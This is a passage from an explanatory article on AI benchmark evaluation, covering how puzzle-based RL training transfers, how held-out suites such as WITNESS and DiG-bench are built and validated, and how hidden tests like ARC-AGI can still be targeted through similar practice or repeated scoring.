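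This is fairly good evidence of some transfer outside the genre. But the comparison was with the untrained model, so it can't separate the effect of practising rule discovery from that of similar training on other tasks. A control group trained on games with stated rules would help separate the two.

Stojanovski and colleagues found much larger effects when they tested their models on categories of puzzle other than the ones used in training. Training on algorithmic tasks raised accuracy in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised accuracy in algebra by 21.8 percentage points. But training on algebra or games lowered accuracy on puzzles in the style of the original ARC by about 2 points.

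Oddly, practice on games helped more with algebra than with another game. Formatting may partly explain this. The training gave a bonus for laying out answers correctly, and the researchers attribute the initial jump in reward to the model learning the layout. If the checker rejects correct answers in the wrong layout, a model that learns the layout will score higher in every category. The researchers didn't train a model on formatting alone, so the size of this effect is unknown.

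Established benchmarks are a stricter test of transfer. After training on Reasoning Gym's mathematical puzzles, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 0.5 on GSM8K. A Llama model of similar size gained 1.1 points on MATH and 0.5 on GSM8K. Each score has a standard error of 0.7 to 1.2 points, so only Qwen's gain on MATH is clearly distinguishable from chance.

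Two other experiments trained models on puzzles and also found gains on other tasks. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@32 on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems rose from 16% to 36% after further training on constraint puzzles alone. That training included both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the gain can't be credited to either alone. In *PuzzleCraft*, Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues (2025) trained models to reassemble scrambled photographs. Qwen models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters then gained an average of 2.6, 3.0 and 1.9 points, respectively, across other image benchmarks.

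### Between checkable and open-ended tasks

Much of what people want from a model, such as good advice or a clear explanation, can't be checked by a program. Developers usually train these skills with a reward model, a second model that has learned from human preferences to rate whole responses. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared this method with RLVR. Each run used the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model, the same training algorithm and 5,000 prompts, so only the type of prompt and the source of the reward differed.

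The table gives four of their tests, two with checkable answers (MATH500 for mathematics and HumanEval for code) and two that rate open-ended conversation.

| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

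Transfer was asymmetric. Training on conversation raised mathematics and code scores almost as much as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics did, but RLVR on mathematics produced less than half of the possible gain on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. More data with checkable answers is unlikely to close the gap, since a comparison model trained on 46 times as many such prompts reached only 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

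Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may already reflect whether an answer is correct and well reasoned. Their starting point also matters, because they trained a base model, which has had little practice at answering questions. Most of the gain on checkable tasks appeared with only 1,000 prompts, which looks more like drawing out an existing ability than teaching a new one. Better formatting can't explain the gain in mathematics, since only 1.8% of the base model's MATH500 answers were correctly reasoned but badly formatted.

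A model that has already had extensive post-training would have less of this easy improvement left. The 24-point gain on HumanEval from training on mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how much a frontier model's coding would improve with more training on mathematics.

### Why the same training can help one model and hurt another

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tasks outside mathematics and code, one model's score rose while the other's fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help in every other area.

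To explain this, the researchers modelled reasoning in two steps, in which a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes a model favour the strategies that worked in training. In an idealised version of their theory, where a model always succeeds if it picks a valid strategy, the chance of success on a new task after training is

$$\frac{P_0(S \cap M)}{P_0(S)}$$

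where $P_0$ is the probability that the original model chooses a given set of strategies on the new task, *S* is the set that training favours there and *M* is the set that works.

Suppose a model chooses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and training eliminates C while keeping the ratio of A to B the same. The model's success rate on a new task rises from 30% to 37.5% (30/80) if only B works, and falls from 20% to zero if only C works. The same training can therefore have opposite effects on two models that start with different habits.

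Cheng and colleagues found some support for this in Qwen's answers to 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those strategies may have been rare rather than new, since 16 attempts would often miss a strategy that the model used 2% of the time.

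The theory also fits Pang and Wang's result. Working backwards was valid on their hardest problems, and the model could do it, but the original training had not made it the preferred strategy there.

### From small models to frontier models

Across these experiments, varied training tasks are more consistently associated with wider transfer than tasks that closely resemble the test. Pang and Wang improved transfer by adding less similar problems, and the MuSR gains from closely matched material didn't carry over to another test of the same genre. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) likewise reports that agents trained in several environments performed better in new ones.

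Transfer also depends on the training domain. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares statistical bounds on performance for models trained in one of four domains and tested in the others. Nine of the twelve pairings of training and test domain improved on the base model. Training on mathematics helped in all three other domains, while training on database queries transferred least well to mathematics.

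The training method seems to affect transfer, but it doesn't determine it. Cheng and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on mathematics made Gemma worse at every kind of task outside mathematics, while RLVR gave mixed results. Yet RLVR produced the drop to 6% on string functions, and supervised fine-tuning produced the large gain on HumanEval.

None of these experiments gives a number that can be applied to a frontier model. Two models of similar size responded differently to identical mathematics training, and the 27-billion-parameter model learned from games on which the 9-billion-parameter model learned nothing. The main difficulty may also change as models improve. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 97.8 on the WITNESS games when given the rules, so its main difficulty was discovering them, while the untrained 27-billion-parameter model struggled even when it knew the rules. Training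 on hidden-rule games might therefore improve a frontier model's ability to discover rules more than it improved the smaller model's.

Frontier developers can also use far more varied environments than the 22 games in WITNESS, which should favour wider transfer. But their models have already learned the answer formats and basic problem-solving habits that probably account for some of the gains in small models, so the same training may improve them less.

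The small experiments are useful mainly for showing what can happen. Training can raise a model's score by more than 20 points on unseen benchmark items without raising it on another test of the same genre. It can also raise scores on tests that look nothing like the training. A frontier model's benchmark score is consistent with either outcome, so evaluators have to measure transfer on new tasks.

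## How is a held-out suite of the same genre built?

A held-out suite should be similar enough to the target benchmark that a model with the relevant skill does well on both, but different enough that training aimed at the benchmark doesn't help. Its builders decide which features to copy and which to replace. They then have to show that people can solve the new tasks and that the suite isn't simply harder than the benchmark.

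### What to copy and what to replace

Ning and colleagues built the WITNESS path puzzles on ARC Prize's game software and scored them with ARC-AGI-3's efficiency formula. But they gave models the board as text characters instead of a grid of coloured cells, and told them which key submits a finished path. The models have to work out which keys move them in which direction and what makes a path valid.

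*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) keeps the hidden goals of ARC-AGI-3 but drops the grid. Its 70 handmade games show the player a short string of text, usually a single line. In one, lilies grow only where roses have died, and in another, knaves tell the truth whenever knights outnumber them. Many games include a sandbox where players can experiment without using up their limited moves.

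| | ARC-AGI-3 | WITNESS | DiG-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the player sees | Grid of coloured cells | Grid drawn in text characters | Short string of text |
| Rules | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Goal | Hidden | Known | Hidden |
| Score | Efficiency relative to humans | Efficiency relative to humans | Games won |
| Evaluation games | 135 | 25 | 70 |
| Of these, unpublished | 110 | 17 | 49 |

Changing a task's format can greatly change its difficulty. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4% on the semi-private games. Battleday and colleagues rewrote five of the public games as text, and the same model cleared every level of all five, taking a median of 24 steps per level, compared with 23 for people. The comparison is rough because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, so the text versions aren't exact copies, and because the DiG-bench harness let the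 model keep its reasoning between moves. Even so, much of the original difficulty probably lay in reading and handling the grid.

The format also affects some models more than others. When Ning and colleagues replaced their text board with the raw grid, the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 fell from 22.8 to 11.0, while Opus 5's score barely changed. A suite in a new format can therefore widen or narrow the gap between two models' scores even if neither company targeted the benchmark.

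### New combinations and new elements

A held-out suite needs new rules, at least. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical test of whether two games are different enough, based on the length of the programs that solve them. Suppose each game can be solved by its own 100-line program. If a single program of 100 lines or fewer can solve both, the games are too similar. For *ARC-AGI-2*, the previous benchmark in the series, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) had reviewers compare the puzzles side by side and flag any pair that one program would probably solve.

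These tests compare a benchmark's tasks with one another. A held-out suite also has to differ from the tasks used in training, which outsiders usually can't see. Ning and colleagues could make this comparison for the models they trained. They sorted their games by primitives, the elementary rules that combine to make a game.

The 22 training games include eight classic ones, each based on one primitive from the 2016 video game *The Witness*, and 14 with newly generated rules. Of the eight validation games, four combine trained primitives in new ways and four use new primitives. For example, a model might practise one game in which the path must visit every dot and another in which it must separate black squares from white ones. A new combination would require both at once, while a new primitive might require the path to cross equal numbers of red and blue cells. A model could handle the combination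 by recognising two familiar rules, but it would have to discover the colour-counting rule from scratch.

For another company's model, the split is less informative, because nobody outside the company knows which of the WITNESS rules its training covered.

### From a rule to a finished game

WitnessForge, the pipeline that makes the generated games, starts from a rule described in ordinary language. An invented example would be that the path must touch every red cell before any blue one.

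AI agents first write two separate programs that check whether a path follows the rule. On a board with no red cells, for example, one program might accept every path while the other rejects them all. To find such disagreements, the pipeline lists every path on a set of test boards and runs both programs on each one. It uses any disagreement to revise the programs, for up to four rounds, and drops the rule if they still disagree. This catches vague wording and many coding errors, but not a mistake that both programs share.

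The pipeline then removes the rule and counts the valid paths again to check that the rule excludes some paths that would otherwise count. If all 40 possible paths on a board satisfy the red-before-blue rule, a player could ignore the rule and still win. The rule also has to differ from the rules already in the archive, and the pipeline discards any rule that only limits the length of the path.

The pipeline then generates a large pool of levels and keeps a level only if its shortest solution takes at least five actions and if removing the rule would allow more solutions. Simple strategies that ignore the rule must fail, and random play must succeed no more than 0.4% of the time. These filters rejected 97% of the levels, mostly because random play could solve them or because they had too many solutions. The 760 remaining levels imply a pool of roughly 25,000.

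The levels also have to rule out wrong rules. A player of the red-before-blue game might decide that the path must avoid blue cells altogether, and would keep winning as long as the levels allowed it. The pipeline therefore keeps a list of plausible wrong rules and makes sure that the stored solution to at least one level breaks each of them. A solution that crosses a blue cell after the last red one would break the rule against blue cells. The check can still fail, because a level can have several solutions and one of the others may obey the wrong rule. It also misses any wrong rule that isn't on the list.

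Finally, a language model plays the finished game without being told the rule, to test whether a player can discover it. (This follows the main text of the WITNESS paper; in the appendix's step-by-step listing, people do this test.) A separate audit rewrites all the filters and tries new strategies on the levels, and the software replays every stored solution. Five of the 42 candidate rules failed at some stage, most often because models couldn't learn them. These checks remove unfair games, but they may also remove rules that people could discover and current models can't.

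### Keeping out blind search

The limit on random play addresses a problem ARC Prize ran into in 2025, when it released three early ARC-AGI-3 games and ran a contest on three hidden ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) acknowledges that search without reasoning could beat some of the games. The four entries that completed the most levels all used what ARC Prize calls "smart random" play. The winner, StochasticGoose, trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, then mostly tried those. It completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions, or about 14,000 per level.

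Scoring for efficiency reduces the reward for this kind of play. Another entry, which included a language model, completed only five levels but scored 8.0%, while the runner-up completed 13 levels and scored 6.7%. StochasticGoose still had the highest score, 12.6%.

For the full benchmark, the developers ran random players for up to a million steps per game. They also mapped the positions a player can reach in a level and estimated the chance of winning by luck, which they capped at 1 in 10,000. They allowed exceptions for tutorial levels, one of which has a 1 in 355 chance. WITNESS has a looser limit of 0.4%, or 1 in 250, but its filters also test some simple strategies that do better than random play.

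Neither limit stops a model from writing a program to search for the answer. Ning and colleagues ran Opus 5 on the private games in a harness with code tools, and its score rose from 30.6 to 68.1. When they counted only levels whose winning moves the model worked out without code, the score fell to 4.4. This count is strict, because it also excludes every level after the first one solved with code. But it suggests that a suite meant to test rule discovery may measure programming skill instead if models can use code.

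### Showing that people can solve it

All three suites are presented as fully solvable by humans, but they were tested to different standards. For ARC-AGI-3, ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it on first sight. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games this way and released 135. DiG-bench required only one person to beat each game on a first attempt. Many of its players came from puzzle-solving communities, and some played for more than an hour without a break. The WITNESS players were team members who hadn't seen the rules.

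The ARC-AGI-3 standard is still low. If only one person in ten could solve a game, there would be a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers would solve it. In ARC Prize's records for the 25 public games, all ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. Across all the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded, so a perfect score is well above average human performance.

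*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a related objection to the earlier benchmark. It argues that when every task is solvable because those that testers failed were discarded, this is weaker evidence of good design than if every task created had turned out to be solvable. A later version, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, estimates that people solved at most 53% of the semi-private puzzles they attempted.

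Human results also set the scale for efficiency scores. ARC-AGI-3 compares a model with the upper-median finisher from the public, while WITNESS uses the average of successful plays by team members. If the team members needed half as many moves as the public would, the same play by a model would earn a quarter of the score, because the formula squares the ratio of human moves to model moves. Scores on the two suites are therefore not directly comparable.

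### Finding out what makes the games hard

People's success shows that a game can be won, but not which skill it tests. To find out, Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, with no advice on strategy. The model won 69 of the 70 games with the rules and 18 without them, so the main obstacle in DiG-bench, at least for this model, is finding the rules. On the one game it still lost, it completed seven of eight levels instead of two. It also almost stopped using the sandbox, since it had little left to discover.

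Ning and colleagues tested whether extra text would help even without the rules. On their validation games, they gave models general advice on experimenting, matched in length to the text containing the rules. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7 with no extra text, 68.8 with the advice and 98.6 with the rules, so most of the improvement came from knowing the rules.

The same test can show that a suite belongs to a different genre. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six visual puzzle games, including one about clearing a path through blocked traffic. Telling models the rules improved their knowledge of the rules far more than their success at the puzzles. In two of the games, an early move can make the board unsolvable without warning, and models kept choosing moves that looked like progress. The puzzles mostly test planning, so they would be a poor check on a gain in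 rule discovery, even though they look like ARC-AGI-3.

### Where the new tasks come from

Builders can write tasks by hand, generate them with a program, alter old ones, or collect tasks that appeared after a model's training ended.

| Source | Cost | Distance from the target | Typical flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handmade | High for every task | Designers can choose it | Few tasks, and designers repeat their habits |
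| Program-generated | High at first, then low | Limited by the generator | Tasks share a hidden template |
| Altered old items | Low | Very close | Little is new except the surface |
| Dated after training | Low, if others publish the tasks | Close, if the source is the same | Difficulty changes from year to year |

Handmade games are expensive because people have to invent, build and test each one. Gregory Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that the foundation hired eleven game developers for ARC-AGI-3. Every game began as a half-page description for colleagues to criticise. After internal testing, outsiders tried the game, and the developers reworked it if those players couldn't beat it.

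Once built, a generator can replace most of this labour. *EnigmaForge* (2026) describes one that makes written mysteries from a hidden set of facts. A solver program confirms that each puzzle has exactly one solution, and that deleting any clue would allow a second. The generator can make a new set whenever evaluators want one, so there is no fixed list of answers to leak. But a company that has the generator, or builds a similar one, can also make unlimited practice material. Success on fresh puzzles is then evidence that the model hasn't memorised answers, but not that its skill extends beyond the generator's patterns.

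Altered items stay closest to the original benchmark. The simplest method is to put new numbers into an old problem, but Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that this covers only a tiny part of the range of possible problems. Larger changes can affect how scores are distributed. *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (2026) converted puzzles from a linguistics olympiad into a format where the solver matches items to their translations. Two experienced competitors did as well overall on the converted puzzles as on the originals, but they now tended to get a puzzle either entirely right or entirely wrong. With only two people, the unchanged average is weak evidence that the formats are equally hard.

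Tasks published after a model's training work best where someone else regularly publishes comparable material, as mathematics competitions do. Nobody runs an annual contest of hidden-rule grid games, so evaluators have to create new games themselves. WITNESS and LongPuzzleBench are both designed so that their makers can add or replace games over time, which lets them test a model on games created after its training.

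### Checking that the suite isn't simply harder

If a model scores 80% on a benchmark and 60% on a held-out suite, the model may have overfitted to the benchmark, or the suite may be harder. The GSM1k test, by Zhang, Da and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to rule out the second explanation. To imitate GSM8K's grade-school problems, human writers saw three of them at a time and wrote new problems that needed the same number of steps. Independent solvers and auditors cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. The researchers removed another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, because language models can make more mistakes with larger numbers.

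In the first of three checks comparing the finished sets, people were shown four GSM8K problems and one new one, and tried to pick the odd one out. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In the second, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from the new set, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

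The third check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, so neither could have learned from it. Both scored about the same on the two sets. The control is clever but weak here, because such old models solve so few problems of either kind that a difference in difficulty would barely show. Hidden-rule games have the same problem. The best models at ARC-AGI-3's release scored 0.5% or less, so their scores are of little use for judging whether another suite is harder.

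Human results can also mislead if builders use them to select tasks. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a rebuilt ImageNet test set whose images were matched to the old ones by how often people agreed with an image's label. Models still scored 11.7 points lower on the new set. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop to the matching. After they measured agreement again and corrected for the error, only 3.6 points remained unexplained.

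The error arises because a small panel gives a noisy measurement. Suppose a builder has a pool of new games that are harder than the benchmark's, and keeps those on which ten testers did as well as people do on the benchmark. Some of these games really are easier than the rest of the pool, but others had lucky testers. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, the true average solve rate of the selected games is

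$$\bar{s}_{\text{selected}} = \frac{n}{n+k}\,\bar{s}_{\text{target}} + \frac{k}{n+k}\,\bar{s}_{\text{pool}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average solve rate of each group, *n* is the number of testers per game, and *k* is larger when the games in the pool are more alike in difficulty. If people solve 60% of the target games and 50% of the pool, and *k* is 4, ten testers per game give a selected set with a true solve rate of about 57%. The testers' own results would suggest a perfect match. Forty testers would bring the figure to 59%, and a fresh group of testers could measure whatever gap remained.

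A suite that is harder than the original can still be useful for comparing models. On the rebuilt ImageNet and another rebuilt image test, scores fell but the order of the models stayed almost the same, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to more than one extra point on the new one. If a suite is harder for every model, an unusually large drop in one model's score still needs an explanation, which might be targeting or something like trouble reading the new format.

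### Deciding which tasks to publish

Suite builders can publish some tasks so that outsiders can judge their quality, and keep the rest private to make them harder to train on. Zhang, Da and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95% on it. They also set aside a few finished problems that they never sent to any model, in case the main set leaked through the companies' interfaces. When Ning and colleagues tested models with the written rules provided, they used only the validation games, so that no company would receive the rules of the private ones.

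If the published and private tasks are equally hard, a gap between a model's scores on them is a useful warning. Battleday and colleagues sorted their games into seven tiers by how hard they were for models, then published three from each tier. Gemini 3.1 Pro won similar proportions of the public and private games, and people were about equally efficient on both. Chollet and colleagues divided the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the public, semi-private and private sets. They did this because the public puzzles in the first ARC benchmark were easier than the private ones, which made the scores hard to compare.

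ARC Prize expects a system that hasn't overfitted to have scores within one point of each other on the different ARC-AGI-2 sets, but chance alone can produce a larger gap. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports a solver that scored 76.1% on the public set, which its developers had used for tuning, and 72.9% on the semi-private one. With 120 puzzles in each set, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 3-point gap could easily be chance.

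For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation gave the private games different mechanics from the public ones so that practice on the public games would help less. This makes the private games a better test of generalisation, but it is another reason to treat the gap between public and private scores as only a rough sign of overfitting.

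## Can a hidden test still be targeted?

Keeping test items secret stops a developer from training on them, but the developer can still train a model on new tasks in the same style, and anyone who submits repeatedly can learn from the scores. Both happened with the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks, which consist of static grid puzzles.

### Practising for puzzles nobody has seen

In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and must apply the same transformation to a new grid. For ARC-AGI-1, the organisers published 800 puzzles and kept 200 hidden. Each puzzle uses a different transformation, so memorised answers don't help with new ones. But the hidden puzzles have the same format as the public ones and use the same small set of ideas, such as objects, enclosure and simple arithmetic.

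Suppose every puzzle combined two of 50 basic operations. That would make 1,225 possible pairs, and a million generated practice puzzles would cover each pair about 800 times. A hidden puzzle could have a completely new layout, but the model would already have practised its pair of operations. The model's score on the hidden set would accurately measure its skill at puzzles of this kind, but not how it handles an operation outside the 50.

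Entrants in the ARC competitions openly prepared in this way. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates endless variants of the 400 training puzzles, and a separate collection of 400,000 ARC-like puzzles. The methods used in 2020 were cruder and searched through combinations of hand-written operations. The best single entry that year solved only about 20% of the private puzzles, but all the entries taken together solved 49%. The organisers concluded that much of the private set was of little use for measuring general intelligence.

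The *ARC-AGI-3* paper states a belief that dense practice on ARC-style tasks, "either incidentally or intentionally", similarly affected commercial models' scores on both earlier benchmarks. Its only published evidence is a passage in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour codes. Public puzzles picked up from the web could explain this as well as deliberate practice on synthetic tasks could. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues also regard the models' ability to adapt to somewhat unfamiliar tasks as genuine progress.

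To measure how much such practice helped, the organisers would need two versions of a model, one trained with ARC-like material and one without, and only the developer could make them.

ARC-AGI-2's organisers matched the difficulty of its public and private sets so that scores on the two would be comparable. But a closer match also makes the public puzzles a better guide to what a developer should practise.

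### How far the scores rose

NVIDIA's NVARC team won the 2025 competition, solving 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It used synthetic puzzles and test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on the examples inside each hidden puzzle before answering. Late that year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself and 54% with a harness from the startup Poetiq that repeatedly checked and revised its answers. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that by mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

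ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed the 85% target on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. According to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the system used open-source AI and had no internet access. A leak of the hidden puzzles is therefore unlikely to explain the score, but the result doesn't show how well the system would do on other kinds of puzzles.

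Some very small models suggest that the skill needed to score well can be narrow. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. A model of that size has nothing like the general abilities of a frontier system. But a program called CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 with only 76,000 parameters and no practice puzzles, since it trains only on the puzzle it is solving. Narrow methods can therefore score well with or without practice on similar puzzles, and a high score alone isn't enough to tell which kind of preparation produced it.

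ARC-AGI-3 gives developers less to copy than ARC-AGI-2 did. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one, whereas most ARC-AGI-3 games are hidden and have different mechanics from the public ones. Developers can still invent practice games with mechanics that the public games lack. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's Standard harness, which shows that scores on hidden games with unfamiliar mechanics can rise quickly, whatever the cause.

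### Learning from repeated scores

Each reported score reveals a little about the hidden tasks. The private set of ARC-AGI-1 had only 100 puzzles, which did not change after 2019 and were used in four competitions. Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores on it, and call this a significant risk of overfitting.

Simply choosing the best score causes some inflation. Suppose *k* submissions all have the same true accuracy *p* and make independent errors on *n* tasks. The top score will on average be about

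$$p + m_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $m_k$ is the expected value of the largest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000. If every submission would solve 50% of such tasks in the long run, the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy by the following number of points.

| Submissions | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
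|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 19.3 | 6.1 | 1.9 |

An entrant can inflate their score more by combining the information in many scores. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, they could submit 500 sets of random answers, keep the 250 or so that score above 50%, and answer each question by majority vote among them. The combined entry would score about 65% on the test but 50% on new questions. ARC puzzles are much less vulnerable to this method because each answer is a whole grid, which a random guess almost never gets right.

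The organisers' remedy was to use one hidden set for the running leaderboard and another for the final result. This works as long as nobody uses the final scores to guide further submissions to the same set.

Other remedies change what the leaderboard reveals. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that updates an entrant's score only when a submission beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, and then rounds the new score to the nearest step. With a step of one point and a previous best of 60%, the leaderboard still shows 60% after a submission that scores 60.6%, but shows 62% after one that scores 61.7%.

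The random-answer trick then fails because nearly all of the random submissions produce the same displayed score. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the displayed best score grows at most in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

On an ordinary leaderboard with $n$ tasks, a determined entrant who makes $k$ submissions can create an error proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 1,000 tasks, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies that error by 10 but the Ladder's error bound by only about 1.1.

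*The Reusable Holdout* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues, presents an algorithm for protecting a hidden dataset that an analyst consults many times. For each question, such as how accurate a classifier is, the algorithm computes the answer on both the training data and the hidden data. If the two roughly agree, the analyst sees only the training figure and learns almost nothing new about the hidden data. If they disagree, the analyst sees the hidden figure with random noise added, and the answer counts towards a fixed limit. The noise makes each answer depend very little on any single hidden item.

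Dwork and colleagues tested the method on data with 10,000 variables, none of which was related to the labels. An analyst who used an ordinary hidden set to pick 500 promising variables built a classifier that scored 63% on that set, although its true accuracy was 50%. With the new method, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

This is hard to apply to a frontier model because its developer has no training score that should match its benchmark score. Neither method detects practice on problems that resemble the benchmark's. If a model has mastered a benchmark's style of puzzle, the Ladder will correctly report a high score.

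### Why reuse often does little harm

In practice, repeated scoring has distorted results much less than these examples might suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Rebecca Roelofs, Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues, examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle. Entrants could repeatedly check their scores on one hidden dataset, while a second, used only once, decided the final ranking. If entrants had overfitted to the first dataset, their scores should have fallen on the second. The researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

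Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test after researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the original images. All the models scored lower on the new images, but their ranking largely held and the newer models' lead grew slightly. This also suggests that the years of selection had not produced gains specific to the original images, since such gains should have shrunk the newer models' lead on the new ones.

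One reason is that real submissions are far from independent. Entrants use similar methods and training data, so their models tend to fail on the same items. If the chance errors in any two scores have a correlation of 0.9, the inflation from choosing the best score is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-0.9}$, or about 0.32, which reduces the 19-point figure in the table to 6 points. Also, most entrants are trying to build a better model, and few submit answers designed to extract information about the test.

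Reuse is an even less likely explanation for the 2026 ARC result. ARC Prize received 98,208 entries across its two competitions. Choosing the best of 10,000 equally good, independent submissions on 120 puzzles would add only about 18 points by chance, whereas the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose by 67 points in a year.

These studies are reassuring about repeated scoring, but they provide much less evidence about training on material that resembles the test. Kaggle usually draws both of its hidden datasets from the same source, and Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce ImageNet's original method of collecting images, so a model specialised in that kind of data would pass both checks.

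### What else can cause a drop

Recht and colleagues also explain why a lower score on new data doesn't prove overfitting. Let *A* be a model's accuracy, *S* the old test set, *D* the whole population of tasks from which it came, and *S′* and *D′* the new equivalents. The drop is then the sum of three differences:

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'})$$

Adapting to the old test set affects the first difference. The second arises if the new tasks are harder or of a different kind, and the third comes from chance in which new tasks the builders selected. Engstrom and colleagues later attributed most of the drop on the rebuilt ImageNet to the second difference.

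The same problem affects the gaps between ARC's own sets. In 2024, the organisers counted a score as overfitted if the public and semi-private results differed by more than 10 points. An entry by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues solved 62.8% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles and 47.5% of the 100 semi-private ones. That 15-point gap has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A difference in difficulty might, since the organisers suspected that the sets weren't equally hard. Greenblatt's entry scored about the same on both sets, which suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain the gap, although two solvers can find different puzzles hard.

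The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) also reports that Poetiq had noticed many language models scoring much worse on the semi-private puzzles than on the public ones, and it calls contamination the likely cause. Poetiq expected its own system's score to dip on ARC-AGI-1 too, but thought ARC-AGI-2 might be less affected because its sets were more closely matched. If so, unequal difficulty probably accounts for some of the drop on ARC-AGI-1.

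### Do private benchmarks stay useful for longer?

If secrecy protected benchmarks well, private ones should remain informative for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this effect in 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the leading models and those models are close to the highest performance seen on it. Their index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

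$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

SE is the estimated standard error of the difference between the two scores. An index near 1 means the top five are practically indistinguishable, and Akhtar and colleagues treat 0.7 or more as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated. Saturation did not differ meaningfully between public and private benchmarks. It tended to be higher in older benchmarks and lower in those with more test items.

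The researchers argue that secrecy stops helping once developers know what kind of tasks a benchmark contains, because they can keep optimising for that kind of task without seeing the items. This explanation fits the history of ARC-AGI, but the study doesn't test it directly.

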